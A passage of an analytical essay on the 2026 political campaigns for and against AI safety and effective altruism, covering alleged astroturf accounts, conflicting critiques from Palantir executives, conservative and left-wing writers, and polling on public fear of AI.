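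The spike shows that these accounts reacted to the same event, but people can do that without coordinating. Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. Johnston also found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, and from a few on the left who think fears about safety are hype. A similar study of accounts that spread Coxon's warning would be a useful comparison, since it might find just as many with ties to safety organisations.

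In *INVESTIGATION*, published in the Stanford Review, a student publication, Justin Wang (2026) makes roughly the opposite accusation. He alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, through political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups. Much of this could be accurate without being sinister. Advocacy groups exist to plan campaigns, and people who believed that AI might kill everyone would naturally plan one.

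Deception would be a better reason to object to the campaign than the fact that it was planned. The newsletter Obsolete reports that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to two X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". Two weeks before someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, later blamed the attack on the inflammatory language of "doomers". If Johnston and Lorenz are right about who was behind the account, some of the rhetoric that people held against the safety movement came from its opponents.

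### Critics who can't all be right

The people attacking effective altruism in late 2026 disagreed about what was wrong with it. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the New Republic, argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Sankar thought the movement threatened American technology, while Williams thought it was too close to the AI companies to stop them. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous, and that what they said about AI safety was "bullshit".

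Even Palantir's executives gave different explanations. Three days after Sankar blamed an ideology, chief executive Alex Karp suggested on CNBC that companies such as Anthropic talk about the destruction of humanity because they want the government to cap their liability when their models go wrong. Novak (2026), in *Palantir CEO Says AI Apocalypse Hype Is Mostly About Dodging Liability*, found Karp's appearance bizarre but thought this part made some sense. Karp's theory would explain why a company might exaggerate the danger, but not why an employee like Coxon would resign, since Coxon has no liability to cap.

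*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the conservative group Foundation for Freedom Online, compares AI safety with "trust and safety", the work of deciding what people may post on social media, which the group regards as censorship. The group points to researchers who moved into AI safety from fighting disinformation. It also objects to METR, because proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies could give METR a powerful position, and because METR's chief executive has argued for open borders.

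It's reasonable to ask who would choose such evaluators and who would check their work, but a chief executive's opinion of borders doesn't affect whether METR's tests are accurate. The group also mentions that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its money from the federal government. In 2026 that meant the Trump administration, which would be unlikely to fund a partisan scheme against Trump.

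In a single month, opponents of AI safety described it as a philosophy about shrimp and future people, a way to avoid lawsuits, and a new name for content moderation. These definitions have almost nothing in common except that each ties the term to something its audience already dislikes. Chau had complained that the term was used loosely, and the movement's opponents were adding to the problem.

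### Worry outside the movement

Widespread public fear of AI suggests that AI safety is more than a project of effective altruists. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That would be more than 150 million adults, far more than there are effective altruists. If Sacks attributed this fear to EA's money, he would have to explain how that money influenced so many people who have never heard of EA.

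The 63% figure is less informative about how afraid people are. A "moderate" risk may mean 2% to one person and 40% to another, and someone who gives that answer may still vote entirely on other issues. Forlini also suggests that hostility to AI grew after the administration began its attacks. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that public attention to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year. But Coxon's resignation, the executives' statements and the attacks on EA came within days of each other, so nobody can say which had the effect.

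Trump's supporters are divided. More than 60 of his loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asked him in a letter from the group Humans First to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. Their request goes further than SB 1047, whose author had rejected a licensing system. Bannon has also joined Bernie Sanders in opposing the technology industry.

Effective altruists played a part in the origins of Humans First, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, and some of Trump's allies wonder whether it is "astroturf", a campaign that hides wealthy backers behind ordinary citizens. A list of its donors would help settle the question. It would be much harder to argue that donors gave Bannon his opinions, because he disagrees about how to deal with China with many of the people who fear human extinction from AI, and he had been attacking globalist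 elites for years before anyone asked him to sign a letter about AI.
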